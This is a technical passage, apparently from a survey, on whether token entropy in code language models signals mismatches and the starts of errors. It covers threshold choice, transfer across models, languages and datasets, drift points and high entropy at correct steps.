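| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.13 | 0.93 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 64% | 36% |
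| StableCode-3B | 1.10 | 0.92 | 11.3 | 5.6 | 65% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.22 | 0.91 | 14.0 | 8.5 | 63% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.17 | 0.91 | 12.6 | 7.1 | 61% | 34% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.32 | 0.89 | 18.7 | 11.9 | 66% | 42% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.62 | 0.90 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 61% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.71 | 0.91 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 60% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.91 | 13.9 | 10.4 | 61% | 46% |

For every model, most warnings are correct, but most mismatches get no warning. Accuracy is 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points higher than it would be with no warnings at all, and the gain is largest for Qwen3-0.6B, the model with the most mismatches.

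The rule misses almost two thirds of mismatches, despite an AUROC of 0.93, because many mismatches have higher entropy than most matches but are still below 1.13 nats. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but it would also produce many false alarms, because there are more than eight matches for each mismatch.

The low share of mismatches caught is also surprising because the classes were balanced, which was supposed to make the classifier sensitive to mismatches. The final threshold recognises 98% of matches and 36% of mismatches, so it would be right only 67% of the time on balanced data. The AUROC of 0.93 implies that a much better threshold for balanced data exists. If j is the largest amount by which the share of mismatches above any threshold exceeds the share of matches above it, the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − j)²/2. So j must be at least 0.63, and the best threshold must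 be at least 81% accurate on balanced data. The validation set probably had the natural mix of classes, so choosing the most accurate threshold on it undid the balancing.

A more sensitive threshold would raise many false alarms. For instance, a threshold that catches 80% of mismatches and flags 17% of matches would satisfy this limit. In every 1,000 steps, it would flag 85 mismatches and miss only 21, but it would also flag 152 matches, so almost two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

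Entropy was the classifier's only input, so these scores don't show whether the simpler 1 − p_max would have done as well.

### Choosing a threshold by the cost of mistakes

Maximising accuracy treats a missed mismatch and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to flag a step whenever the chance of a mismatch is above 1/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and 25% when a miss is three times as bad.

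The invented coefficients from earlier can turn these percentages into entropies. They describe balanced data, in which the log-odds of a match are 1.2 − 3H. In the real data for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, matches outnumber mismatches by 8.5 to 1, which adds ln 8.5, or 2.14, and makes the log-odds 3.34 − 3H. The rule flags a step when this falls below ln c, so the threshold is (3.34 − ln c)/3:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Flag when the chance of a mismatch exceeds | Threshold (nats) |
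|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 1.48 |
| Equal | 50% | 1.11 |
| 3 times | 25% | 0.75 |
| 8.5 times | 10.5% | 0.40 |

The last row corresponds to a cutoff of 0.5 for the regression on the balanced data. Balancing the classes and then choosing the more probable one therefore treats a miss as 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be sensible for some purposes, but the ratio depends on how often mismatches occur, not on how bad each kind of mistake is.

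He et al. measured how the threshold affects the number of flags when DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B writes programs for HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. At the learned threshold of 0.985 nats, the rule flagged 2.8% of steps. It flagged 7.8% when the threshold was half a nat lower and 0.8% when it was half a nat higher. The lowest of these thresholds might be acceptable if each flag only triggers a little extra computation. A programmer who has to look at every flagged token would probably prefer fewer warnings.

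Some methods set the threshold without estimating these costs. One example comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens that a larger one accepts or rejects. *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding* (2025) averages the entropy of the uncertain steps in a validation set and rounds the result to the nearest of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. That scale is coarse, since a change of 0.5 nats changed the number of flags about threefold for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

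The threshold can also be a percentile. *EARL* (2025), a study of models that write hardware descriptions, highlights the tokens whose entropy is above the 80th percentile for the same answer. This method adapts to any model, but it marks about a fifth of the tokens in every answer, even one with no mistakes. It can therefore help a reader choose which tokens to check first, but not judge whether the answer contains a mistake.

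Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement*, measure uncertainty at each step as U, which is 1 minus the gap between the two largest probabilities. They treat a token as suspicious if U has risen since the previous step. Its suspiciousness is U multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the new U to the previous one. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.55, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 scores only 0.11, although the second token is more uncertain. The method also gives later tokens less weight, because repairing the earliest fault matters most. On patches for Java bugs, it located faulty tokens with an average accuracy between 0.59 and 0.70. Because the score uses the gap instead of entropy, this result provides little evidence about entropy itself, but a similar relative rule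 could work with entropy too.

### Does a threshold carry over to other data?

The nine thresholds differ by a factor of two, so a value learned for one model is a poor guide to another. He and colleagues also tested whether one model needs different thresholds for different programs. They relearned the threshold for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on 666 data-science problems and got 0.974 nats, compared with the original 0.985. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems with a very different style of prompt, they got 0.918. They conclude that the threshold depends on the model and not on the task, and they recommend relearning it only after fine-tuning or another change to the model's confidence.

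The first comparison is weak evidence because the 666 problems are a subset of BigCodeBench, which also supplied the data for the original threshold. The second does use a different dataset. A difference of 0.07 nats is small compared with the 0.7 nats between the lowest and highest of the nine models. Still, the evidence comes from one small model, and both tests use data-science problems.

The number of flags may change even if the best threshold stays the same. The threshold for Qwen2.5-7B flags about 7% of teacher-forced steps, according to the calculation above. When the model wrote its own programs, the same threshold flagged 0.85% of steps on HumanEval+ and 4.4% on MBPP+, which both contain short Python exercises, and 9.7% on DevEval, whose problems come from whole code repositories. Part of the difference may be due to teacher forcing on code in somebody else's style. The precision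 of these flags is also much harder to measure, because once the model's program differs from the reference, there is no longer a reference token for each step.

Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, used the same procedure to learn thresholds on what they call the BigCode dataset, presumably BigCodeBench. They then applied the thresholds to HumanEval with three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, and two of the models solved fewer problems than with ordinary greedy decoding. The researchers attribute this to differences between the two datasets and doubt that such thresholds generalise.

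The experiment provides little support for that explanation. The test had only 31 problems, and one model solved one more while the other two solved one and two fewer. Two of the three models also did worse on BigCodeBench, where the thresholds should have worked best. The decoder can also lower the score by choosing badly after a correct flag. Testing the transfer itself would require counting how many of the flagged steps in the new dataset are mismatches.

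### Other programming languages

Models predict some programming languages much better than others. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) ranked languages for 18 models by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal. Java, Go, C# and PHP had the lowest perplexity, and Shell, Perl, R, Ruby and C had the highest. In a calibrated model, average surprisal equals average entropy, so a threshold learned on Python would probably flag more steps in Perl than in Java. This wouldn't be a fault if the model also makes more mistakes in Perl, but the workload from false alarms could change a lot between languages.

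Differences of this kind also appear in larger models. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next write seven common operations for graphics processors in several forms of code. Average entropy in TVM IR, a compiler's internal format, was 1.7 times as high as in CUDA, Nvidia's widely used language, for gpt-oss-120b and 1.6 times as high for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The models generated the code freely, and no tokens were labeled correct or incorrect, so these averages show that entropy depends on the language but not whether the best threshold does.

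*Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable measurement of mismatches for C, using models with 6.7 and 9 billion parameters that reconstruct C source code from compiled programs. The study applied teacher forcing to 100 functions in each of four set-ups. The top-1 token matched the reference at 80.9% to 87.5% of steps, close to the range for Python, and the reference token was among the top five at 95.6% of steps on average.

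The average match rate was 74% for keywords and 76% for identifiers (the names of variables, functions and types), but 87% for operators and 88% for literals and for structural tokens such as brackets. Compilation discards many names, along with qualifiers such as `const`, so a model can only guess them. A large part of the mismatches in keywords and identifiers is therefore not evidence of whether the reconstructed program works.

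Mächtle and colleagues recorded ranks, not entropy, in this part of their study, so it gives mismatch rates for C but doesn't test entropy as a warning. Those rates still allow a rough estimate of the warning's precision. Suppose a threshold caught 36% of mismatches and flagged 2.4% of matches, as it did for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, whatever the mismatch rate. At the highest mismatch rate for C, 19.1%, about 78% of its warnings would be right. If a better model mismatched at only 5% of steps, about 44% would be right.

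### Larger models

*HE-SNR* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on larger models. It tested two models from the Chinese company Meituan, LongCat-Flash-Lite with 68 billion parameters and LongCat-Flash with 560 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3 billion in the smaller model and 26 billion in the larger. The test data were records of 500 successful attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model fixes real problems in software repositories. The researchers fed these records to each model and compared its predictions with the recorded tokens, using only commands, file paths and code changes, after removing comments and formatting.

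Wang and colleagues compute entropy over the ten most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. When the top-1 token matched the record, the entropy was almost always close to zero. When it didn't, the values clustered around ln 2 and ln 3 (0.69 and 1.10 nats), where the model divides its probability about equally between two or three tokens. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same clusters, both on this data and on mathematics problems, so the difference between matches and mismatches isn't limited to small models. The paper doesn't give an AUROC, so we can't tell whether entropy separates the two better or worse here than in the models of up to 8 billion parameters.

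A cutoff of 1.1 nats, typical for the DeepSeek-Coder, StableCode and Qwen2.5 models, would flag none of the examples in the peak at 0.69 nats. A lower cutoff would flag them, but many are ties between equally acceptable tokens, such as single and double quotation marks. The records also came from another language model, so a mismatch here often means only that the two models would have written the same step differently.

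Wang and colleagues use a threshold of (ln 3 + ln 4)/2, or 1.24 nats, to select difficult steps for a score that predicts how well a partly trained model will do on SWE-bench after fine-tuning. Other thresholds near 1.24 predicted the results about equally well. The value lies within the range that He and colleagues learned, but this is probably a coincidence, since Wang and colleagues' choice doesn't depend on how many mismatches lie above the threshold.

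LongCat-Flash's training records support the advice to relearn a threshold when the model changes. During the model's adaptation from contexts of 32,000 tokens to 128,000, the number of steps with entropy above 1.24 nats rose sharply after 200 training steps, although its SWE-bench results had improved. Supervised fine-tuning then lowered entropies again. It improved predictions on average but made them worse on the steps that were still above the threshold. An alarm with a fixed threshold would have gone off much more often and then less often, without tracking changes in the model's ability in either case.

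No comparable measurement exists for the strongest current models, several of which don't return the probabilities it would require. A better model should have fewer mismatches, which lowers the precision of any warning unless entropy also separates matches from mismatches better. In Wang and colleagues' data, the match rate was consistently above 90%, but those records may be easier to predict than code written by people.

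Results are also less encouraging when the target is an actual fault in generated code. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) used token probabilities to estimate where such faults lie. Raw probabilities had a skill score of −0.28, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average fault rate. The score was still quite low after Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to a single number, as He and colleagues did with entropy.

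## Where errors begin in a generated sequence

When a model generates text freely, one wrong token can make many later tokens wrong, because each prediction depends on the text so far. Teacher forcing hides this effect by replacing each wrong token with the correct one before the next prediction. In free generation, entropy tends to be high at the token where an error begins and low on the tokens that follow from it. High entropy can therefore help find where an error starts, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the error, and most high-entropy steps don't start one.

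### Drift points in failing programs

He et al. looked for drift points, where a failing program departs from a correct one, in code that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote for HumanEval with greedy decoding. They converted each failing program and its reference solution into syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program nest, and went through the two trees in parallel. They flagged a line if it had a different control statement (such as `if` instead of `for`), a different comparison or logical operator, different loop or branch boundaries, or a different block structure. An annotator then checked each flagged line and marked the exact token where the drift began.

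This produced 46 drift points, one in each of 46 programs, and 2,889 other steps from the same programs. Their entropies in nats were:

| | Drift points | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Median | 1.26 | 0.03 |
| Upper quartile | 2.01 | 0.34 |
| Mean | 1.39 | 0.30 |

Three quarters of the drift points have entropy above 0.63 nats, while three quarters of the other steps are below 0.34. The entropy at the median drift point is about that of an even choice among three or four tokens.

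However, the result comes from one model and 46 cases. Half of these drift points are above 1.26 nats, but with so few cases, the true share for similar programs could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. He et al. acknowledge that the annotator may have been biased and that comparing structure can miss errors such as a wrong variable name. The study therefore covers structural errors, which may well have higher entropy than other errors.

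Forty of the 46 drift points (87%) are at the start of a line, where many different statements could come next, so entropy is often high there even when the code is correct. Most of the 2,889 other steps are inside lines, and He and colleagues don't give separate figures for line starts that aren't drift points. Some of the gap between 1.26 and 0.03 nats may therefore come from the position rather than the error.

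Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation*, found a similar pattern under teacher forcing. For the smallest DeepSeek-Coder model, keywords were 7.6 times as common at mismatches with entropy above 0.8 (presumably in nats) as in the code overall. This fits the drift-point result, since Python keywords such as `return`, `if` and `for` often begin a line, but it is again hard to separate error from position.

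### The first hallucinated token

More evidence comes from ordinary text. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on source documents. Annotators had marked hallucinations, which are passages that contradicted the source or had no support in it. Snel and Oh recomputed the token probabilities for answers from Mistral-7B and from Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These answers contained about 6,900 marked passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

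The hallucinated tokens were grouped by their position in the passage, and each group was compared with the unmarked tokens. Entropy separated the first token from the unmarked tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models, but the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens.

This result is based on far more errors than the drift-point study, and the models tested include one with 70 billion parameters, although it dates from 2023. The AUROC for the first token varied widely between responses, so a high average doesn't mean the signal works in every answer. Snel and Oh also note that deciding what counts as a hallucination is partly subjective.

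Studies that count every wrong token can make entropy look almost useless, even if it detects the first token of an error fairly well, because the AUROC drops after that token. The AUROC for a mixed group of errors is the average of the AUROCs for its members. If an error spans seven tokens, with an AUROC of 0.8 for the first and 0.52 for each of the other six, the AUROC for all seven is 0.56.

The weak results for faults in generated code may be partly because only the first token of a fault carries a signal. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* labelled every token that a small repair would change. Token probability identified these tokens with an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. If the explanation is right, scores should be higher for short faults. On HumanEval+, where most repairs changed only about seven tokens, GPT-4o's score was higher,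 at 0.66, but Qwen's was 0.51. The explanation is plausible, but these results don't settle it.

### Why entropy falls after the error

One of the HumanEval tasks is to write a function called `intersperse`, which inserts a given number between neighbouring items in a list. With the list `[1, 2, 3]` and the number 4, it should return `[1, 4, 2, 4, 3]`. Suppose a model writes this:

```python
def intersperse(numbers, delimiter):
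    if not numbers:
        return []
    return [numbers[0], delimiter] + numbers[1:]
```

This function inserts the number only once and returns `[1, 4, 2, 3]`. The reference solution builds the list in a loop, starting with `result = []` where this program has its second `return`.

The following probabilities are invented. At the start of the last line, the model gives 0.40 to `return`, 0.35 to `result`, 0.15 to `if` and 0.10 to `for`, so the entropy is 1.25 nats. At each later step, one rival token gets all the remaining probability:

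| Token written | Its probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| `[` | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| `numbers` | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| `[` | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| `0` | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| `]` | 0.99 | 0.06 |

The 1.13-nat threshold that He and colleagues learned for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B would flag only `return`. The model's confidence in the later tokens is reasonable, because the function has to return a list and the first item is an obvious way to begin it. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have low entropy on those tokens, because entropy measures uncertainty about the next token given the text so far, and that text now includes the mistake.

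The example also shows that where an error starts can be a matter of judgement. A correct one-line solution could also begin with `return`, so the model could still complete the program correctly after that token. Doing so is much harder once it has written `[numbers[0], delimiter]`, but by then the entropy is low.

Duan and colleagues report a case where a model had to write a function to remove the oldest item from a cache. The correct code used `next` to find that item, but the model wrote `self`, continued with a call to `self.buffer.popitem`, and built the remaining code around this wrong operation.

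Part of the fall in entropy is unrelated to errors. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that when a word spans several tokens, the later tokens have higher average certainty than the first. This held in all five models it examined, probably because the first token helps to select the word and the others complete it. Similarly, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured entropy while Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions. Entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and then dropped sharply, which they say is expected because the start of an answer limits what can follow.

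Sok and colleagues also tested whether errors begin at the first token by supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model write the rest. Across 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. A random first token lowered accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the token and observed the effect. However, the correct token also reveals part of the answer, and at least half of the errors remained.

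Entropy doesn't always return to normal after an error. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving competition mathematics problems. They divided its solutions into paragraphs and used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to identify the invalid ones. Average entropy jumped in the paragraph where an error began and stayed higher than usual in later invalid paragraphs.

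This is consistent with the results for single tokens. A long solution contains many new decisions after the first error, and a paragraph's average entropy includes all of them. Entropy falls most clearly within a word, a name or a line of code, where the first token largely determines the rest.

Zhu and colleagues also report that more than 85% of errors began in the first 30% of the solution. But wrong solutions tend to be longer, and most of the extra length comes after the error, which makes the error appear earlier as a share of the whole.

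*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) found that in models that reason about images, hallucinated outputs had more frequent jumps in entropy and longer stretches of low entropy. The paper treats this as a statistical association and doesn't conclude that the jumps cause the hallucinations.

### Correct answers also begin with high entropy

Snel and Oh compared the first hallucinated token with all kinds of unmarked tokens, many of which only continue a word or phrase. Comparing the start of a wrong answer with the start of a correct one is a harder test.

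In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) aligned 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B at the step where the model gives the answer itself, such as a person's name after several introductory words. Entropy peaked at this step whether the answer was right or wrong. It was somewhat higher for wrong answers, but the two groups overlapped heavily and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). If the test used all 500 answers, this p-value corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.55.

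The step with the highest entropy did not reliably mark where the model chose its answer. It was the answer step in only 20% of cases and within one step of the answer step in 32%.

Sok and colleagues got better results with short answers, where the model names its answer immediately. The entropy of the first token predicted whether the answer was wrong with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85, depending on the model and the set of questions. All these comparisons are between tokens in the same position, so entropy carries some information about errors beyond the fact that a new answer is starting. But the 0.8 on RAGTruth and the gap in medians for drift points probably overstate how well entropy separates wrong decisions from correct ones.

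An error can also begin after the first token of an answer. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith. They examined wrong answers to short questions, limited to cases where the model had given a total probability of at least 20% to tokens that could begin the correct answer. In roughly 80% of these cases, the model's first token fitted the correct answer and a later one didn't. Checking only the start of each answer would miss where these errors begin.

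### One or two branching points in a wrong output

Errors can be concentrated at a few tokens without entropy revealing them. An example comes from text-to-SQL, which turns a plain-language question into a database query. Many systems begin with schema linking, in which a model lists the tables and columns the query needs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, fine-tuned a DeepSeek model for this step and tested it on BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark.

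Researchers compared the model's output with the correct list and called the first token that differed a branching point. They then replaced that token with the correct one, let the model continue, and did the same at the next difference. More than 90% of the wrong outputs had only one or two branching points.

Suppose the correct list contains the table `lap_times` and the model starts to write `races`. The procedure replaces the first token with `lap`, and the model can then easily complete the name. The whole wrong name therefore counts as one branching point, even though it may have contained several wrong tokens. The outputs are also short lists with little room for many separate errors, so the same figure may not hold for long programs.

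Chen and colleagues suggest using branching points to decide when the system should stop and ask a person for help. Most wrong outputs have only one or two, so a person would need to make few corrections. The model's probabilities were of little use for detecting these points because they were concentrated near 1 for both correct and incorrect predictions. Errors that begin at such high probabilities have low entropy, so an entropy threshold would miss them. Chen and colleagues attribute the high probabilities to the overconfidence of fine-tuned models, and they detect branching points from the network's internal activations instead.

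### Most alarms are still false

Even when entropy rises at the start of errors, a threshold on it can produce mostly false alarms, because other steps greatly outnumber those starts. In the study by He and colleagues, a threshold of 1.26 nats would catch 23 of the 46 drift points, where errors begin. If 5% of the 2,889 other steps also exceeded it, there would be about 144 false alarms, and only 23 of 167 alarms, or 14%, would mark a drift point. Many of the false alarms would be choices between valid alternatives.

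The 5% is an assumption, because He and colleagues don't report this share. Their summary figures suggest that it is reasonable, though. A mean of 0.30 nats and the three quartiles together imply that the highest quarter of the other steps has an average entropy between 0.83 and 1.17 nats. If the values in that quarter become exponentially rarer as entropy rises, between 4% and 8% of the other steps are above 1.26 nats. The conclusion is similar over a wider range:

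| Assumed share of other steps above 1.26 nats | False alarms | Drift points caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 58 | 23 | 28% |
| 5% | 144 | 23 | 14% |
| 8% | 231 | 23 | 9% |

These figures cover only programs that failed. In normal use, nobody knows in advance which programs will fail, and correct programs produce false alarms too. He and colleagues' decoder, with a learned threshold of 1.13 nats, flagged 2.33% of steps when DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote programs for HumanEval+. The 46 failing programs average 64 tokens. If all 164 programs were that long, they would contain about 10,500 steps and produce about 244 flags. Slightly more than half of the 46 drift points have entropy above the threshold, so about one flag in ten would mark a drift point. This estimate is rough, partly because the decoder also changed some of the tokens it flagged.

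The starts of hallucinations are even rarer. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, calculated that a hallucination in RAGTruth begins after a supported word with a probability of 0.006 and continues to the next word with a probability of 0.902. Suppose entropy has bell-shaped distributions of equal width for starts and for ordinary words, and separates them with an AUROC of 0.8. A threshold that catches half of the starts would then also flag about 12% of ordinary words. Among 1,000 words that follow supported text, it would catch 3 of the 6 starts and raise about 116 false alarms, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

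Entropy is more useful for finding the mistake in a program already known to be wrong. Under the 5% assumption, the 167 alarms amount to 3.6 per failing program. Checking those tokens would find the drift point half of the time, compared with about 6% for the same number of tokens chosen at random. Checking the first token of every line would find 87% of the drift points without calculating entropy, but it would probably mean checking more tokens. He and colleagues don't compare the two approaches.

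## High entropy without an error

By the estimate for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, only about one flag in ten marks the start of an error. Many of the other flags come from steps where the model splits its probability among several correct continuations.

### Several correct continuations

Suppose a model has to write a Python function that returns the positive numbers from a list. After the line `def positives(numbers):`, it gives a probability of one third each to `return`, `result` and `#`. The first can begin a one-line solution, `return [n for n in numbers if n > 0]`. The second can begin `result = []`, followed by a loop that adds each positive number. The third begins a comment, and either solution can follow it. The entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, but none of the three tokens is an error.

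That entropy is clearly above the thresholds that He and colleagues learned for four of their nine models. If a fourth opening, such as an `if` that handles an empty list, were equally likely, the entropy would be 1.39 nats, which is above all nine thresholds.

A reference solution contains only one of these three openings. If reference solutions used each equally often, the top-1 token would differ from the reference two times in three. High entropy would then predict mismatches quite well, although none of them would need fixing. The same happens when a program sets a width and a height and could set either first.

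Suppose the model has written `return [n for n in numbers if n` and assigns a probability of one third each to `>`, `>=` and `<`. The entropy is again 1.10 nats, but only `>` is correct. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so no score computed from them can distinguish the harmless step from the risky one.

Ordinary text has even more of these choices between equivalent wordings. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", which mean the same thing but start with different words. In *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026), Yu, Wei and colleagues point to "essentially" and "basically", which are often interchangeable.

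Yu and colleagues compare the rank of the reference token with its expected rank, Σ i·p_i, where p_i is the probability of the i-th most likely token. For three equally likely tokens, the expected rank is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2, so a reference token in second place is unremarkable. For probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the expected rank is 1.04, and a reference token in second place suggests the model has something to learn. Their formula gives the second case 1.27 times as much weight in fine-tuning as the first. This can make training less sensitive to harmless mismatches, but it can't warn a user during generation because the calculation needs the reference token.

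### Missing knowledge and variation in the text

Researchers distinguish uncertainty due to missing knowledge (epistemic) from uncertainty in the text itself (aleatoric). *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with Vänern, Sweden's largest lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", a model that is unsure of the next word probably lacks a fact. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, and no amount of training would narrow them to one.

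The usual mathematical definition compares versions of a model that are all plausible given the training data. Suppose there are two such versions. If both give two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, each version has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it from variation in the text. If one version gives the first token a probability of 1 and the other gives the second token a probability of 1, the average of their predictions also has an entropy of 0.69 nats. But each version has zero entropy, so all the uncertainty comes from the difference between them, which more training data could resolve.

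A user normally has only one version of a model. Its entropy can reflect both variation in the text and gaps in the model's knowledge, because a model that hasn't learned a fact often spreads its probability over several answers. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that per-token entropy can't separate the two by itself. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), by Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, however, treats a single model's entropy as a measure of variation in the text.

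*Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) estimated uncertainty from missing knowledge and uncertainty from variation in the text for individual tokens in several models. Uncertainty from missing knowledge correlated more closely with the loss on the actual next token than with entropy, while uncertainty from variation correlated more closely with entropy. This suggests that high entropy more often reflects variation in the text than missing knowledge.

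Even a perfect method for separating uncertainty due to an ambiguous prompt from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge wouldn't separate harmless uncertainty from errors. If a user asks for a sorted list without saying whether it should be ascending or descending, even a perfect model would be uncertain, but the user may accept only one order. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* makes this point about ambiguous prompts. Conversely, a model may be uncertain about a project's naming conventions and still write code that works.

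### Using a larger model to label uncertainty

Ahdritz and colleagues wanted to label the two kinds of uncertainty in ordinary text, where nobody knows the true probabilities, so they used a larger model as a substitute for the truth. They selected tokens at which LLaMA 7B's entropy was in a narrow band, such as 1.4 to 2.1 nats. If the entropy of LLaMA 30B or 65B was near zero at the same position, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. If the larger model's entropy was in the same band, they counted the uncertainty as variation in the text. The text came from Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data, so the larger model couldn't have memorised them.

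They then trained linear classifiers to predict these labels from the 7B model's internal activations alone. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.94 with the 30B model's labels and 0.93 with the 65B model's, while the best entropy threshold reached only 0.54. The same classifiers scored 0.82 and 0.79 on program code, although they were trained only on Wikipedia text.

Entropy scored low partly because, by design, all the tokens in the test had similar entropy. Over the full range, the entropies of small and large models are strongly correlated. The experiment therefore shows that the same entropy can have different causes at different steps, and that the model's activations carry information about the cause that its entropy doesn't.

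The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because Ahdritz and colleagues left out tokens for which the larger model's entropy fell between the two groups. Including those tokens lowered accuracy from about 85% to 75%. They also balanced the two labels, so the results don't show how many high-entropy tokens in normal text come from missing knowledge. The larger model may also lack the relevant knowledge, in which case a gap in knowledge is labeled as variation. The labels don't record whether the smaller model's top-1 token was wrong.

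The researchers also tried a test that did not need a larger model. They repeated the prompt and placed a candidate answer after the first copy, expecting a model to adopt the suggestion more readily if it lacked knowledge. The test gave an AUROC of around 0.7 for LLaMA 7B but failed for the Pythia models.

Later work has reduced the computation needed for such estimates. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reverses the roles of the small and large models, using small draft models to estimate a larger model's missing knowledge at each token. It uses the estimates to detect wrong answers on GSM8K and compares them with a method that has to run the large model several times.

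It is less clear whether isolating missing knowledge improves error detection. Grünefeld and colleagues recorded several kinds of uncertainty while five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters worked on word problems and logic puzzles. Classifiers that used entropy or the uncertainty of the chosen token predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of up to 0.78. Those that used an estimate of missing knowledge did slightly worse. That estimate approximates missing knowledge by how strongly a token's probability responds to small changes in the model's parameters, so a better one might still help.

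### Highlighting uncertain tokens for programmers

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether token probabilities help people find mistakes in code. Thirty programmers each corrected three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex, with up to ten minutes per program. One program had no highlights. Another had highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a probability below 0.694. The third had highlights on tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when fixing the same code. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same number of characters.

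The first kind used the probability of the written token, not entropy. The two are closely related here because, when the written token was also the top-1 token, a probability below 0.694 implies an entropy of at least 0.62 nats.

In a program that converts numbers to base 7, the low-probability highlights fell on `class`, `if`, `else` and `return`, all of which were correct. The highlights based on edits marked only an extra `0`, which was the mistake that made the program fail its tests. The average results were:

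| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per program (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Low-probability highlights had no measurable benefit over no highlights. Programmers were faster with the edit-based highlights than with the low-probability ones (p = 0.003), but the advantage of edit-based highlights over no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed weren't significant. Many participants reached the ten-minute limit, which probably makes the differences in time look smaller than they were.

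The programmers' edits suggest why highlighting the tokens likely to be edited worked better than highlighting low-probability tokens. Programmers left 74% of the low-probability tokens unchanged when these were highlighted and 77% of the same tokens when they weren't, so the highlights had little effect on what they edited. They left 35% of the tokens likely to be edited unchanged when these were highlighted and 54% when they weren't. One participant said the low-probability highlights were "sort of on stuff that it had gotten right".

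The study was small, and its edit predictor had an unusual advantage because it was based on people's fixes to the same programs. The study shows that accurate highlights can help, but not that anyone can produce equally accurate ones for new code.

### Design choices in Verilog

Keywords also have high entropy in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. *EARL* measured entropy at more than 210,000 tokens written by a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Over 80% of the values were below 0.15 (presumably in nats), and a small minority were above 0.6. Tokens such as `always`, `if`, `assign` and `posedge` had high entropy, while module headers and lists of inputs and outputs had low entropy.

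Many of these keywords begin one of several valid designs. For example, a circuit that passes on one of two inputs can be written as a single line, `assign y = sel ? a : b;`, or as an `always` block containing an `if` and an `else`. Both describe the same circuit, so when a model splits its probability between `assign` and `always`, either choice is correct.

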